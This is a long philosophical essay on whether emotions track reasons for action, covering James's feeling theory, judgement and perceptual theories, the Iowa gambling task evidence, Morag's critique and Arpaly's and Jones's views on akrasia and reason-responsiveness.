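# Do emotions track reasons for action? Emotional feelings, reasons and commitments

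## What emotions are about, how they feel and what reasons are

Emotions, such as fear, anger, grief and joy, are experiences people have in response to things that matter to them. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have asked what emotions are and whether they help or hinder the people who act on them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, theorists mostly agree on what emotions are typically like but disagree about their nature, and they still debate whether emotion's influence on thought and conduct makes people more or less rational.

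Many philosophers now take a fairly hopeful view of that influence. They hold that a frightened person has often detected a danger, and an angry person a wrong, and that dangers and wrongs give people reasons to act. Assessing this view requires some understanding of what it is for an emotion to be about something, what the feeling contributes, and what a reason is.

### A hiker meets a bear

Suppose a hiker meets a bear. She first jumps back by reflex, before she has thought about it. Then she notices a gap in the rocks and deliberately climbs through it.

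Meanwhile she is afraid, and her fear has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes them using a similar case of a grizzly on a hiking path. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous. Her heart rate and blood pressure rise. She has an unpleasant feeling, her eyelids lift and her jaw drops, she is inclined to flee, and her attention focuses on the bear. Theorists disagree about which of these parts make the episode an emotion and which only accompany it.

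People also use the word "fear" for a standing condition. Someone may be afraid of bears for forty years but not think about them for most of that time. Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni, in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, give the example of Sam, who can count as angry with his father even while asleep. Sam's anger in that sense is a disposition, or tendency, to have episodes of anger about his father. Most philosophers use the word "emotion" only for the episodes. The hiker's fear is an emotion in this sense because it starts, peaks and fades, perhaps within minutes.

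Such an episode has a felt character, meaning there is something it is like to be in it. The hiker may not notice that she is afraid, because her attention is on the bear. Some theorists go further and allow for emotions that nobody feels at all, though fewer philosophers accept this.

Her fear is also about something. Philosophers call this directedness *intentionality*, a term that here has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. A belief that it will rain has intentionality, but a tickle does not, or at least it is not about anything outside the body. Moods are harder to classify because it is difficult to say what a grumpy person is grumpy at, unless it is the world at large.

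Since Anthony Kenny's work in 1963, philosophers have distinguished two kinds of object an emotion has. When a hiker fears a bear, the bear is the *particular object* of her fear. The *formal object* is danger, the property she implicitly ascribes to the bear in fearing it. People fear snakes, exams, uncles and death, and in each case they take the thing to threaten them. Other types of emotion have different formal objects, which on one common list include slights for anger and losses for sadness.

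The hiker's fear therefore represents the bear as dangerous, which is its *evaluative content*. (Attitudinal theorists deny this and place the evaluation in the attitude she takes towards the bear.) Because emotions involve evaluations, people can criticise one another's emotions. If the brown shape turns out to be a boulder, a companion can rightly tell the hiker that she has nothing to be afraid of, because her fear does not fit its object. If it is a dangerous bear, her fear is *fitting*, even if it makes her hands shake and so doesn't help her on the rock.

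Fear also makes the hiker ready to act. The American philosopher John Dewey thought this readiness was more central to emotion than the feeling. He wrote in 1895 that when we call a man angry, we are chiefly saying that he "has assumed a readiness to act in certain ways". The frightened hiker is ready to get away from the bear, but her fear alone does not settle whether she heads for the gap in the rocks or the nearest tree.

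### Reasons, actions and reactions

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or feeling something. The fact that the bear is dangerous counts in favour of leaving, whether or not the hiker has seen the bear. Such a reason is usually *pro tanto*, meaning that it has some weight but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, the hiker's reason to leave might be outweighed if her child were standing closer to the bear than she was. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which a person actually acts or feels something.

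When things go well, the reason that favours an action is also the reason for which the person acts. But if a hiker flees a boulder she mistakes for a threat, she acts in light of a danger that does not exist. If a bear stands behind her unnoticed, she has a strong reason to leave but does not think of leaving. Causes differ from both kinds of reason. Adrenaline may explain why she moved so fast, but she did not move in light of it.

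There are reasons for emotions as well as for actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man can justify his anger by citing another person's deprecatory tone, whereas nobody can justify the taste of chocolate. In the hiker's case, the danger is a reason both to fear the bear and to get away from it. This overlap accounts for much of the appeal of the idea that emotions track reasons for action.

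Both of the hiker's movements suited the danger, but only the climb was an action. Philosophers use "action" to mean, roughly, something a person does intentionally, which excludes automatic breathing and blinking. In *Moving Stories*, Dave Ward sets out one account of the difference, drawn from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 work. A person learns by observation that her stomach is rumbling, but she knows that she is going to the kitchen to make a snack through the act of going. Likewise, the hiker finds out that she has jumped much as a companion beside her would, but she does not have to find out that she is climbing through the gap to get away from the bear.

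It is less clear where fear itself belongs. *Why are Actions but not Emotions Done Intentionally* (*Erkenntnis*, 2023) mainly argues that emotions, like actions, are typically bodily processes that respond to reasons closely connected with the person's desires, intentions or projects. Still, people typically undergo their emotions and do not have them intentionally. If that is right, responding to reasons is not enough for *practical agency*, the capacity to guide what one does. An emotion might push the hiker in a suitable direction without her guiding what she does.

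The philosopher Mary Carman (2017), in *Emotionally guiding our actions*, tried to explain how people can guide their own actions when they act emotionally. She proposed that emotional people also care about things. Because they care, they can be aware of what an emotion picks out as a pro tanto reason for an action, and even as the reason for which they should act.

### James: emotion as the feeling of bodily change

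So far the hiker's feeling has been one part of the emotion among several. William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, thought the feeling was the whole emotion. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), he argued that the sight of a bear directly causes bodily changes, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". On his view, we are afraid because we tremble, which reverses the common-sense order in which we meet a bear, are frightened and run.

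James's main argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine being afraid and then take away the quickened heartbeat, shallow breathing, trembling lips, weak limbs and goosebumps. He thought that no fear would remain, only a cold perception that the bear is there and that it would be best to run. He limited this claim to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, setting aside such things as the quiet pleasure of solving a problem. He also admitted that some people disagreed about the result. Even if he was right about it, the result suggests only that fear needs bodily feeling, not that fear is nothing else.

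James also said he would have to give up the theory if someone without any bodily sensation, inside or out, still had strong emotions. In a postscript he reported a case that came close, a fifteen-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had lost all sensation except in one eye and one ear. The boy had shown shame when he soiled his bed, and grief at a favourite dish he could no longer taste. His doctor, Strümpell, added that he got angry with the hospital attendants and seemed afraid of punishment. James replied that these were outward signs and that nobody had asked the boy what he felt. That is a fair point, but the best case then on record was still mild evidence against his theory.

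James's successors raised other objections. In 1929 the physiologist Walter Cannon argued that the visceral changes in fear and anger are too alike to tell the two emotions apart, and later research has not fully settled whether emotions have distinct bodily profiles. Dewey objected that if we are angry because we strike, anger cannot explain the striking. The hiker's case illustrates Dewey's objection. James's order of events fits her jump fairly well, since her body moves and her fear is her sense of that movement. It fits her climb much less well, since she climbs because she is already afraid of the bear.

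The objection that has mattered most for the later debate concerns what emotions are about. The hiker is afraid of the bear, not of her pulse, but a feeling of bodily change seems to be about the body, if it is about anything. It is also hard to see how her fear could be justified or mistaken if it were only a sensation.

James was less open to this objection than the slogan suggests. Near the end of the paper, he wrote that the bodily sensations combine in consciousness with the perception of the object and turn it into an "object-emotionally-felt". So the bear is part of the experience of fear as he describes it. Deonna and colleagues say that philosophers associate the pure sensation view with him "rightly or wrongly". But even on this more charitable reading, only the perception is about the bear. The feeling is still of the body, and James does not explain how combining the two could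 make the feeling itself about the bear.

### Emotion as judgement

Some mid-twentieth-century philosophers, including Kenny and Errol Bedford, started from the idea that emotions are directed at objects. They reasoned that fear is appropriate only if its object is dangerous, and that a mere feeling cannot have this kind of conceptual relation to danger. They concluded that an emotion must be, or at least involve, an evaluation.

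The simplest kind of evaluation is a judgement, and the Stoics identified emotions with judgements. Robert Solomon's *Emotions and Choice* (1973) revived the idea. He wrote that feelings, unlike anger, do not have "directions". If John has stolen my car, I am angry about the theft, not about my believing that it happened. On a common reading of Solomon, and of Martha Nussbaum's later work (2001), my anger at John just is the judgement that he has wronged me. The hiker's fear would then be her judgement that the bear is dangerous. Solomon even argued that people choose their emotions and go on choosing them, a view far removed from James's account of emotion in terms of bodily changes such as trembling.

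Treating emotions as judgements has considerable advantages. Judgements can be true or false, people can give grounds for them, and a judgement that something is dangerous is obviously relevant to what to do. But a ranger reading a report in her office can judge that the same bear is dangerous and feel nothing, and she may also do nothing. Infants and animals get frightened too, and they probably don't assent to propositions. Some people also stay afraid of flying while sincerely judging it safe.

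Judgement theorists answered by specifying the kind of judgement they meant. Solomon described judgements that contain a "core desire", such as the desire to flee, and Nussbaum described judgements dynamic enough to include the turmoil of an emotion. Nussbaum also allowed that a creature without language can accept how the world seems to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "elastic strategy" and describes it as close to empty, because stretching "judgement" far enough makes the theory trivially true. That seems fair, at least where the feeling is concerned, because once bodily changes count as part of the judgement, it is no longer obvious what James and the judgement theorists disagree about.

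Solomon himself came to agree with the critics in part. In the essay that opens Hatzimoysis's collection *Philosophy and the Emotions* (2003), he agreed that the cognitive account had "left out" feelings and said that he had been too dismissive of the body. He explained that he had never meant only conscious, articulate judgements. We make judgements of balance and posture all the time without thinking, and he thought the tensing of muscles in anger was something like these, because it is a felt preparation to act. He called these "judgments of the body" and believed that they supplied what was missing.

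A less strained repair is to add the missing parts. Some philosophers have held that an emotion is a judgement together with a desire and a feeling. The hiker thinks the bear is dangerous, wants to get away, and has a pounding heart. This accounts for everything on the original list, but the feeling is as undirected as before, because only the thought and the desire are about the bear.

Peter Goldie, in *Emotions, feelings and intentionality* (2002), rejected this division of labour. He argued that besides bodily feelings there are "feelings towards", which are directed at the thing the emotion is about. On his view, the hiker's feeling is itself directed at the bear and doesn't depend on a separate thought for its direction.

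This bears on action as well as on the nature of emotion. Suppose that only a thought connects the hiker to the danger. Her fear is then naturally seen as supplying a consideration, "that bear is dangerous", which counts in favour of leaving. A calm person with the same thought would have the same consideration to act on, so we could explain how the hiker guides her actions without mentioning the feeling. That is harder to do if the feeling is itself a way of being directed at the bear. Carman's later paper, *Intentional Feelings, Practical Agency, and Normative Commitments* (2023), raises the problem in this form and tentatively looks to commitments for an answer. If the hiker's feeling is directed at the world, does her fear contribute to what she does by giving her a reason, or in some other way?

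## The case that emotions track reasons for action

Many philosophers would say that the hiker's fear helps her by making her aware of her reason to leave, much as her eyesight makes her aware of the bear.

### The argument in steps

For fear, the argument runs as follows.

1. Fear presents its object as dangerous.
2. So a fear is accurate only if its object really is dangerous.
3. The fact that something is dangerous counts in favour of avoiding it.
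4. A person's fear can be reliable, so that by and large she fears dangerous things and does not fear harmless ones.
5. So when a person with reliable fear is afraid of something, her fear puts her in touch with a reason to avoid it.

Philosophers who accept this usually accept similar arguments about other emotions. Reliable anger would make people aware of wrongs, and so of reasons to protest, and reliable guilt would make them aware of reasons to make amends.

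It is hard to deny that danger gives us a reason to avoid it, provided the reason is only pro tanto. For some other emotions, the link to a reason for action is weaker. Grief presents its object as a loss, but nothing a mourner does will bring the dead person back, so it is unclear which action the loss favours.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that fear is reliable. The claims about how fear presents its object establish only what would make a fear accurate. Tracking also requires reliability, which is why a horoscope doesn't track the future even though it can be accurate or inaccurate.

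*The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion* (Morag 2017) distinguishes two sides of reliability, accuracy and sensitivity. A person's fear is *accurate* if, in general, she would not be afraid were there no danger. It is *sensitive* if she is afraid whenever there is danger and conditions are normal. A smoke alarm that goes off for every fire but also for toast is sensitive but inaccurate, while one that misses half the fires but never goes off without one is accurate but insensitive. Accuracy matters more to the argument than sensitivity, because the conclusion is about people who are already afraid. If the hiker's fear is accurate but insensitive, she will miss some of her reasons, but she can trust the fears she has.

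### Emotions as perceptions of value

The argument fits most naturally with the *perceptual theory*, which holds that emotions are, or closely resemble, perceptual experiences of value. Döring (2007) gives one of the fullest versions in *Seeing What to Do*. She calls emotions "affective perceptions", meaning that a person perceives an object's value by feeling something about it.

Döring became interested in emotions through a puzzle about reasons. She accepts what she calls *internalism*, the requirement that a reason for someone to act must be capable of moving her to act, even if other motives prove stronger. She thinks each of the two standard accounts of motivation meets only half of this requirement. Followers of David Hume explain actions by desires, but a bare desire does not show that an action is worth doing. Döring borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn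 on every radio he sees, though he finds nothing good about having them on. The urge explains what he does but gives him no reason to do it. Followers of Immanuel Kant begin with a judgement about what is right. Such a judgement could justify an action, but Humeans doubt that a judgement can move anyone by itself.

Döring proposes that an emotion can both justify and motivate. She imagines two friends looking at a gorilla in a zoo. Both consider it dangerous, but only one is afraid, because the other trusts the bars. Then the calm friend notices that the cage door is open. Following Goldie, Döring holds that the content of the friend's evaluation has changed, although he would still say that the gorilla is dangerous. The danger now affects him, given his concern to escape unharmed, and he is poised to act.

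Döring calls this perception rather than judgement partly because things can appear a certain way to people who do not accept the appearance. A walker may be afraid of a snake on the path while suspecting that it is only a harmless slow worm. Döring compares such cases with optical illusions. Judging that the snake is dangerous, however, means accepting that it is.

She also argues that people do not arrive at emotions by inference. Suppose someone's behaviour irritates you, and then becomes so over the top that it amuses you. You have not deduced that it is amusing from the fact that it is irritating and excessive. You can point out these features to a friend, but he could accept them all without concluding that the behaviour is funny. He has to see it as funny himself, as a reader sees a stroke with a dot above it as the letter i.

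Döring thinks that an emotion can justify a judgement as directly as a perception can. Someone who sees a cat on a mat can judge that the cat is there by taking her experience at face value, without arguing from the fact that she is having that experience. Döring's main example shows how an emotion that supports a judgement in this way could lead to action. A bystander watches someone harshly punish a toddler who has accidentally dropped his ice cream. In her indignation, she sees the punishment as unjust, takes this at face value and judges that the punishment ought not to have happened.

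So far the bystander has judged only how the world ought to be, and such a judgment need not bear on what anyone should do. A mourner, for example, also thinks that a death ought not to have happened. But the bystander also believes that a protest could help prevent more punishments like this one, and that protesting is within her power and her responsibility. She concludes that she ought to protest. According to Döring, this conclusion moves her because her indignation, which already had motivational force, justifies it.

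The example convincingly describes how people often come to act. It shows that indignation alone does not give the bystander a reason to protest, because she also needs beliefs about what a protest would achieve and whose job it is. The idea that motivation passes along a chain of justification is less convincing. Suppose a second woman hears about the punishment from a trusted friend and calmly concludes that she ought to complain. Döring's internalism implies that this conclusion must be able to motivate her too, but she feels no indignation that could supply the motivation. Either a normative judgement can get its force from something other than emotion, in which case emotion is not the whole solution to the puzzle, or internalism is too strict.

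Döring sets aside questions that matter more for the tracking argument. She considers only what she calls subjective reasons, the considerations that a person takes to justify acting, and leaves open when people are entitled to take their emotions at face value. She says that if we can specify those conditions, and if we can rely on emotions about as much as on our senses, then doing the right thing is mainly a matter of seeing things right. She explains how a fear could present a danger, support a judgement and move someone to act, but she doesn't try to settle whether people's fears are mostly accurate.

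In *Reasons and Emotions*, Tappolet (2018) makes the claim about objective reasons more directly. She argues that the perceptual theory does better than both theories that identify emotions with feelings and *conative* theories, which class emotions with states like desire. If emotions are perceptual experiences of values, they allow us to track our practical reasons when things go well. On this account, the hiker whose fear is accurate is aware of the bear's dangerousness, which counts in favour of leaving.

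The qualification "when things go well" is reasonable. People learn how far away objects are by looking, even though fog sometimes prevents this. But eyesight is trustworthy because fog is the exception and people can usually tell when they are in it. A defender of Tappolet's claim needs to show that emotions likewise fail to track reasons only in exceptional cases, and that people can usually recognize those cases.

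Tappolet and Döring also differ about how much the person must contribute. Döring thinks an emotion makes an action rational from the person's own point of view only if she endorses what the emotion presents. Tappolet thinks someone can respond to reasons by acting on an emotion against her better judgement, so long as she keeps what Tappolet calls "standby control".

### Emotions that were right when judgement was silent or wrong

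Supporters of the tracking view often cite cases in which a person's emotion is right and their considered judgement is not. These cases matter because an emotion that merely repeated a judgement would not make anyone aware of anything new.

Karen Jones collects several arguments that emotions track reasons for action in her essay in Hatzimoysis's collection. The simplest concerns speed. Fear responses can begin before the visual or auditory cortex has processed what set them off, and a creature that reacts sooner has a better chance of escaping. The hiker's jump was a response of this kind, though it was not an action.

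A more striking case comes from the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. A woman with brain damage could not form long-term memories and did not recognise her doctors from one meeting to the next. One doctor hid a tack in his palm and pricked her when they shook hands. She later refused to shake his hand, although she did not recognise him. Jones takes this as affective learning that tracked the woman's practical reasons without giving her any higher-level understanding of them.

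The woman certainly learned something useful without being able to say what it was, but it is less clear how much her case supports the tracking argument. Jones describes what the woman did but not what she felt, so the case may show only that people can learn to avoid things without remembering why. If an emotion is a conscious episode that presents its object in a certain light, keeping her hand back does not by itself amount to having one. The case is also a single incident. She would presumably have learned the same lesson from an accidental prick that was never going to happen again, and then her reluctance would not have corresponded to any danger.

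The philosopher Alison Jaggar describes "outlaw" emotions, which conflict with the outlook a person has absorbed from her society. Suppose a woman sincerely believes that a wife should defer to her husband, but she gets angry when her husband makes an important decision without consulting her. Her belief implies that she has no reason to be angry. Yet she may be right to be angry, and taking her anger seriously may lead her to question the belief. Jones says that such emotions can correct views that are coherent but false, such as ideologies about the status of women and of slaves.

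The best-known example comes from Mark Twain's novel about Huckleberry Finn. Huck has helped his friend Jim escape from slavery, but then decides to turn him in because he believes this is right. When slave hunters give him the chance, he finds himself lying to protect Jim, and he blames himself for his weakness. Döring uses the story to argue that when an emotion and a judgement conflict, the judgement may be at fault. She adds that readers who share Huck's sympathy can, unlike him, take it at face value and come to judge that slavery is inhuman.

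These cases show that emotions can be independent evidence of what matters, and that a person who always overruled them in favour of her principles would sometimes go wrong. They show little about how often emotions are right. Readers admire Huck's sympathy because they already know that slavery is wrong. Someone who sincerely rejects the prejudices of his upbringing may still feel uneasy when a family of another race moves in next door. His unease conflicts with his judgement just as Huck's sympathy does, but nobody thinks he should revise his judgement to suit it. Nothing in the two feelings shows which is the better guide, so we have to think about slavery and about the neighbours to find out.

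### The Iowa gambling task

A laboratory test avoids this problem, because the experimenter can fix in advance which choices are good. The best-known test is a card game called the Iowa gambling task. Players receive a loan of $2,000 in play money and choose cards from four decks, trying to win as much as they can. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, and each card from decks C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Over ten cards, the penalties total $1,250 in deck A or B and only $250 in deck C or D. So ten cards from A or B lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D gain $250. The game ends after 100 cards, but players do not know this beforehand.

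Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues reported the influential results in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They compared healthy people with patients who had damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and who were bad at making decisions. During the game they recorded skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly, and focused on the five seconds before each choice. They also paused the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask the players what they knew and felt about the game.

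The healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to respond more strongly when about to choose from a risky one, before they could say which decks were which. On average, they voiced a hunch around the fiftieth card and could explain the game around the eightieth. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses, and some kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

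Bechara and his colleagues took this to support Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, which holds that people learn to associate emotional bodily states with the outcomes they expect from their options. These states then work as alarms or incentives, sometimes without the person noticing them. If that happened in the game, healthy players were tracking a reason to avoid decks A and B before they knew they had one.

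Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had volunteered. The original questions were along the lines of "tell me all you know", and people often keep tentative ideas to themselves when asked such questions. Maia and McClelland tested 40 students, giving 20 the original questions and the other 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck, estimate its typical wins and losses, and name the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one.

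Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice to mean choosing one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. They did this because decks A and B are ahead early in the game. One of them pays out nine times before its first loss, a penalty of $1,250.

With the questionnaire, a majority of players could identify one of the best decks every time the experimenters asked, starting after 20 cards. Nearly all of those who were choosing well could also give figures that would justify their choice. If anything, players' answers were better than their play. Maia and McClelland concluded that there was no need to suppose unconscious signals were guiding anyone. They noted that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch had not reached statistical significance. They added that although players' knowledge could explain their choices, it might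 not have produced them.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis had never depended on players being ignorant. Its central claim is that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not they are conscious of the signals and however much they know. The patients were still the best evidence, since some knew which decks were bad and still chose from them. Bechara and colleagues also asked why patients who had this knowledge lacked anticipatory responses, if those responses simply reflect what players know.

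Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might cut off a patient's knowledge from both her choices and her bodily responses. They also described work by Fellows and Farah, who reshuffled the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start. Patients with this kind of damage then did as well as healthy players. This suggests that their difficulty was in giving up a habit that had once paid off, rather than in lacking an alarm.

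It is also uncertain what triggered the skin responses. In the original game, the bad decks also had more variable payoffs. When Tomb and colleagues made the good decks' payoffs more variable instead, players responded more strongly before choosing from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Bechara and the Damasios suggested that these responses might have been positive. If so, we cannot tell a warning from an attraction by skin conductance alone.

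Later research has cast doubt on the original interpretation. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory skin responses and success in the game. The relationship is real but modest, with differences in the responses accounting for about 5 per cent of the differences in performance. They also found that few studies reported following standard procedures. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, reported that their players did well although their skin responses did not differ between the decks at any stage. Partial knowledge of the game typically appeared at around the twentieth card. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) describes this result and reports several further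 tests, with payoffs that changed over time, which also failed to support the hypothesis.

In a game like this, a player who wants to win has a reason to avoid a deck that loses money. If her arousal reliably rose before she reached for such a deck, and the rise steered her away, then something in her would be tracking that reason. This would be a much better controlled case than the woman with the tack. But arousal alone is not an emotion that presents the deck as bad, and a sweaty palm is compatible with dread, excitement or simple uncertainty.

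The disappointing results do not refute the tracking view either. Its defenders need not claim that emotions come before knowledge. If the hiker is afraid because a ranger has told her there is a bear ahead, her fear still corresponds to a danger. Nor do they have to accept Damasio's account of how emotions influence decisions. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticizes the idea that decisions depend on sensing one's own bodily responses, but someone could agree with that criticism and still think that fear detects danger.

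The game also makes reasons easier to track, because players have one goal and get quick feedback in dollars. People who are angry at a colleague's remark or ashamed of their career get no comparable feedback. Even in the game, emotions from elsewhere can interfere with decisions, as *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* (2024) found.

### Morag's objection

Morag argues that the idea that emotions track things is a dogma. She distinguishes three versions of it. On the Strong version, emotions are both sensitive and accurate. On the Weak version, they are accurate but need not be sensitive. On the Normative version, they only aim at tracking things like danger and wrongdoing, even if they often fail. She calls these things "core relational themes", a psychologist's term for what philosophers call formal objects. She thinks most philosophers of emotion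 hold the Strong or the Weak version, and that the evidence supports neither.

Morag begins with the experiments that philosophers cite, in which psychologists showed people gory films, conditioned them with electric shocks, asked them to remember the death of someone they loved, or paired pictures with smiling faces. She accepts that most people react to such things in predictable and fitting ways. But most of emotional life takes place at work, at home or in the supermarket, among people with whom we have long and complicated histories. We cannot learn from an experiment with a gory film whether a man's irritation with his sister tracks anything.

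She also doubts that predictable reactions are evidence of tracking. Bears have a characteristic look and way of moving, and evolution could plausibly have equipped people to react to them, but dangers have almost nothing in common except that they are dangerous. So a fear that occurs whenever there is a bear may be a response to bears, and the philosopher who describes it may be adding the idea of danger. Narrowing "danger" to threats to life and limb would mean that fear of exams, public speaking and rejection no longer counted as tracking danger.

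Morag takes her everyday examples from common knowledge. Some count against the accuracy of emotions. We tell people not to take things personally and advise them to count to ten before expressing anger. A man may resent his boss for being domineering because she reminds him of his mother, whether or not the boss is domineering. Someone tempted to be unfaithful may become jealous of a partner who is not. Many people go to psychotherapists because their emotions seem to them out of step with reality. Other examples count against the sensitivity of emotions. The same rude driver annoys us one day and not another, and news of a war sometimes makes us very sad and sometimes leaves us almost unmoved, though we have not changed our minds about either. Morag's case rests on the number of these examples, and she does not claim that any single one refutes the tracking view.

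She proposes instead that emotions do not represent the world at all. A person or thing becomes emotionally vivid to someone when they connect it in imagination with one that stirred them in the past. Whether the resulting emotion fits the situation is a matter of luck, and people judge the fit afterwards.

This criticism of the Strong version is persuasive. People sometimes come home too tired to care about the news, so sadness does not occur whenever there is something to be sad about. The case against accuracy is weaker, because it depends on how often emotions go wrong, which the examples do not establish. People coin phrases for emotions that misfire because misfires cause trouble, but they have no proverb for an appropriate emotion such as fear of an oncoming lorry. Psychotherapy patients are also a skewed sample, since they have already noticed a problem. Morag is right that defenders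 of tracking have no representative sample of everyday emotions, but she does not have one either.

A different reply to her argument about bears is that anything that detects a general property does so through particular signs. A smoke alarm detects fires by responding to particles in the air. The test for fear is whether it changes when the danger changes and the animal stays the same. Döring's gorilla looks no different when the cage door is open, but the calm friend becomes afraid on seeing the door, which suggests that he is responding to more than the look of a gorilla. (The other friend was afraid all along, which fits Morag's view.) Fear of exams also supports this reply, since students tend to be more afraid of an exam when more depends on it.

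The best reply, though, is to give up the claim that emotions are accurate in general. Morag's paper does not undermine the Normative version, and the tracking argument can rely on that version because the argument's conclusion is only about people whose fear is reliable. Careful defenders also limit the claim in this way. Tappolet describes what happens when things go well. Jones, in a later paper that Morag quotes, describes the common view as being that emotions can become reason-tracking mechanisms "with experience and regulation". People would then acquire reliability unevenly. A mountaineer's fear of a particular slope may be very reliable after years in which bad judgements had quick and painful consequences, while the same mountaineer's jealousy is not reliable at all.

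Morag objects that this fallback position attributes implausibly widespread irrationality to adults and does not explain why unfitting emotions occur. The first objection does not seem serious, since most adults are poor at estimating probabilities and we can still say that they are trying to get them right. The second is fairer. A defender could borrow from Morag and say that emotions aim at dangers and wrongs but often miss them because memories of other people and occasions interfere. The defender would still need to argue that emotions have an aim at all, rather than just standards by which we assess them.

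False alarms are also less of a problem for a tracker than they seem. If a hiker would die by missing a bear but lose only a minute by fleeing a boulder, she is better off with a fear that often makes her flee boulders, even though it would be inaccurate by Morag's definition. Such a fear would, however, put her less firmly in touch with reasons. If only one in ten of her alarms came from a bear, being afraid would give her a reason to look again, and perhaps to keep her distance while she did, but it would not yet put her in touch with a dangerous bear.

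So the tracking argument holds for some emotions of some people in some kinds of situation. That is enough to make sense of the hiker's fear, if she knows the woods, but it removes part of the perceptual theory's appeal. Döring hoped that people could normally act on how things appear to them in emotion, without justifying each decision by reasoning. Someone whose emotions are reliable about rock faces but unreliable about her colleagues can do that on the mountain. At work, she needs some evidence besides the anger itself that her anger is the trustworthy kind before she acts on it.

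## The difference between tracking a reason and acting for it

Suppose the mountaineer's fear is completely reliable. She is afraid of a slope only when it is about to slide, and she turns back whenever she is afraid. Her fear then tracks a reason to turn back, but she may not be turning back for that reason. She might find herself physically unable to go on, think herself a coward, and have no idea that anything is wrong with the snow. Several philosophers who defend the emotions think that such a person is missing something, but they disagree about what.

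### Emily leaves her chemistry programme

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks tracking can be enough to make an action rational. Her best-known example, from 2000, is Emily, a student who has always believed she should get a PhD in chemistry. Once in the programme, Emily feels "restless, sad, and ill-motivated". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains, she has good reasons to leave, because her talents do not suit a career in chemistry and the students who are thriving are very different from her. Her feelings respond to this poor fit, but she doesn't realise it. Whenever she reconsiders her plans, she discounts the feelings and concludes that she ought to persevere.

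Emily then acts on her feelings and quits, though she still thinks they are groundless. She understands what they were about only later. From then on she cites the poor fit as her reason for quitting, and it seems irrational to her that she held on to her conviction for so long.

Emily's quitting is an example of *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Philosophers also call this weakness of will or incontinence, and many treat it as the clearest case of practical irrationality because the akratic person's choice is unreasonable by her own standards. Arpaly disagrees because she holds that a person's best judgement is "just another belief". Quitting conflicts with that belief but fits many more of Emily's beliefs and desires, so on Arpaly's view Emily acts rationally even though she cannot make sense of what she is doing.

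Huckleberry Finn is the other standard example. Huck based his judgement that he ought to turn Jim in mainly on the property rights of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and took no account of his affection for Jim. It was his "best judgement" only in the sense that it was his verdict about what was best. Philosophers call cases like his *inverse akrasia*, because weakness of will leads to the right action. Aristotle reports an early version of the idea, an argument by the sophists that folly combined with incontinence is a virtue, because a fool who fails to do what he thinks best will do good.

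Emily's story seems to count against the claim that akrasia, or acting against your best judgement, is always more irrational than following that judgement. This claim is hard to defend, since a person's best judgement can be crazy, and Emily does seem to have done better by quitting than she would have by staying. But her story is compatible with the more modest claim that acting against your best judgement always adds some irrationality, whatever was wrong with the judgement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the traditional view, someone who flouts her own conclusion about the balance of reasons is not reasoning well, even if things turn out well. It would have been better still if Emily had seen that chemistry did not suit her, changed her mind and then left.

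### Jones on trackers and responders

Karen Jones rejects even the modest claim, but she thinks Arpaly's argument against it leaves out the agent. Her essay *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency* (2003), in Hatzimoysis's collection, starts from what she calls a naturalist approach to rationality. Naturalists hold that a rule of good thinking is justified only if it helps creatures like us reach our goals. For example, Louise Antony argues that a rule against all bias would be bad, because nobody could learn a language or develop a well-confirmed scientific theory without some inborn or acquired biases.

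A rule against akrasia might fail in the same way. To test it, a naturalist first needs to know what people aim at when they decide what to do, and Jones looks for the answer in what they regret. People regret overlooking ways they could have helped a friend. They also regret having valued the wrong things, as when they worried too much about what someone would think of them or learned the importance of family too late. So people are trying to act for reasons that really are good, not only for reasons they believe are good. If emotions sometimes track those reasons when judgement misses them, as they did for Emily, then it is an empirical question whether people do better by obeying their judgement.

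Jones thinks that anyone who stops there has given up thinking of herself as an agent. An agent sees herself as able to guide what she does by reasons that she understands as reasons. She cannot regard herself as merely a set of subsystems that respond to their surroundings, as a thermostat does to temperature, or regard her conscious deliberation as just one more of these mechanisms.

She therefore distinguishes two kinds of agent. A *reason-tracker* registers reasons and behaves accordingly, but it need not have a concept of reasons or of itself. Animals can track reasons through innate and learned behaviour. A *reason-responder* guides its actions by reasons that it understands as reasons, meaning that it sees them as justifying one action over the alternatives.

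Responding to reasons takes several abilities. A responder can step back from an impulse, such as the urge to hit a tennis opponent in the face with a racket, and ask whether there is any reason to act on it. She can also recognise when other considerations outweigh or defeat a reason. In Jones's example of defeat, the fact that an object looks green is normally a reason to believe it is green, but not if an experimenter has just told you that your contact lenses tint everything green. Similarly, if the hiker learned that her new medication causes panic attacks, her fear would be a much less reliable sign that the animal ahead was dangerous. Because a responder can adjust to such information, she is likely to track reasons across a wider range of circumstances than a creature that cannot reflect.

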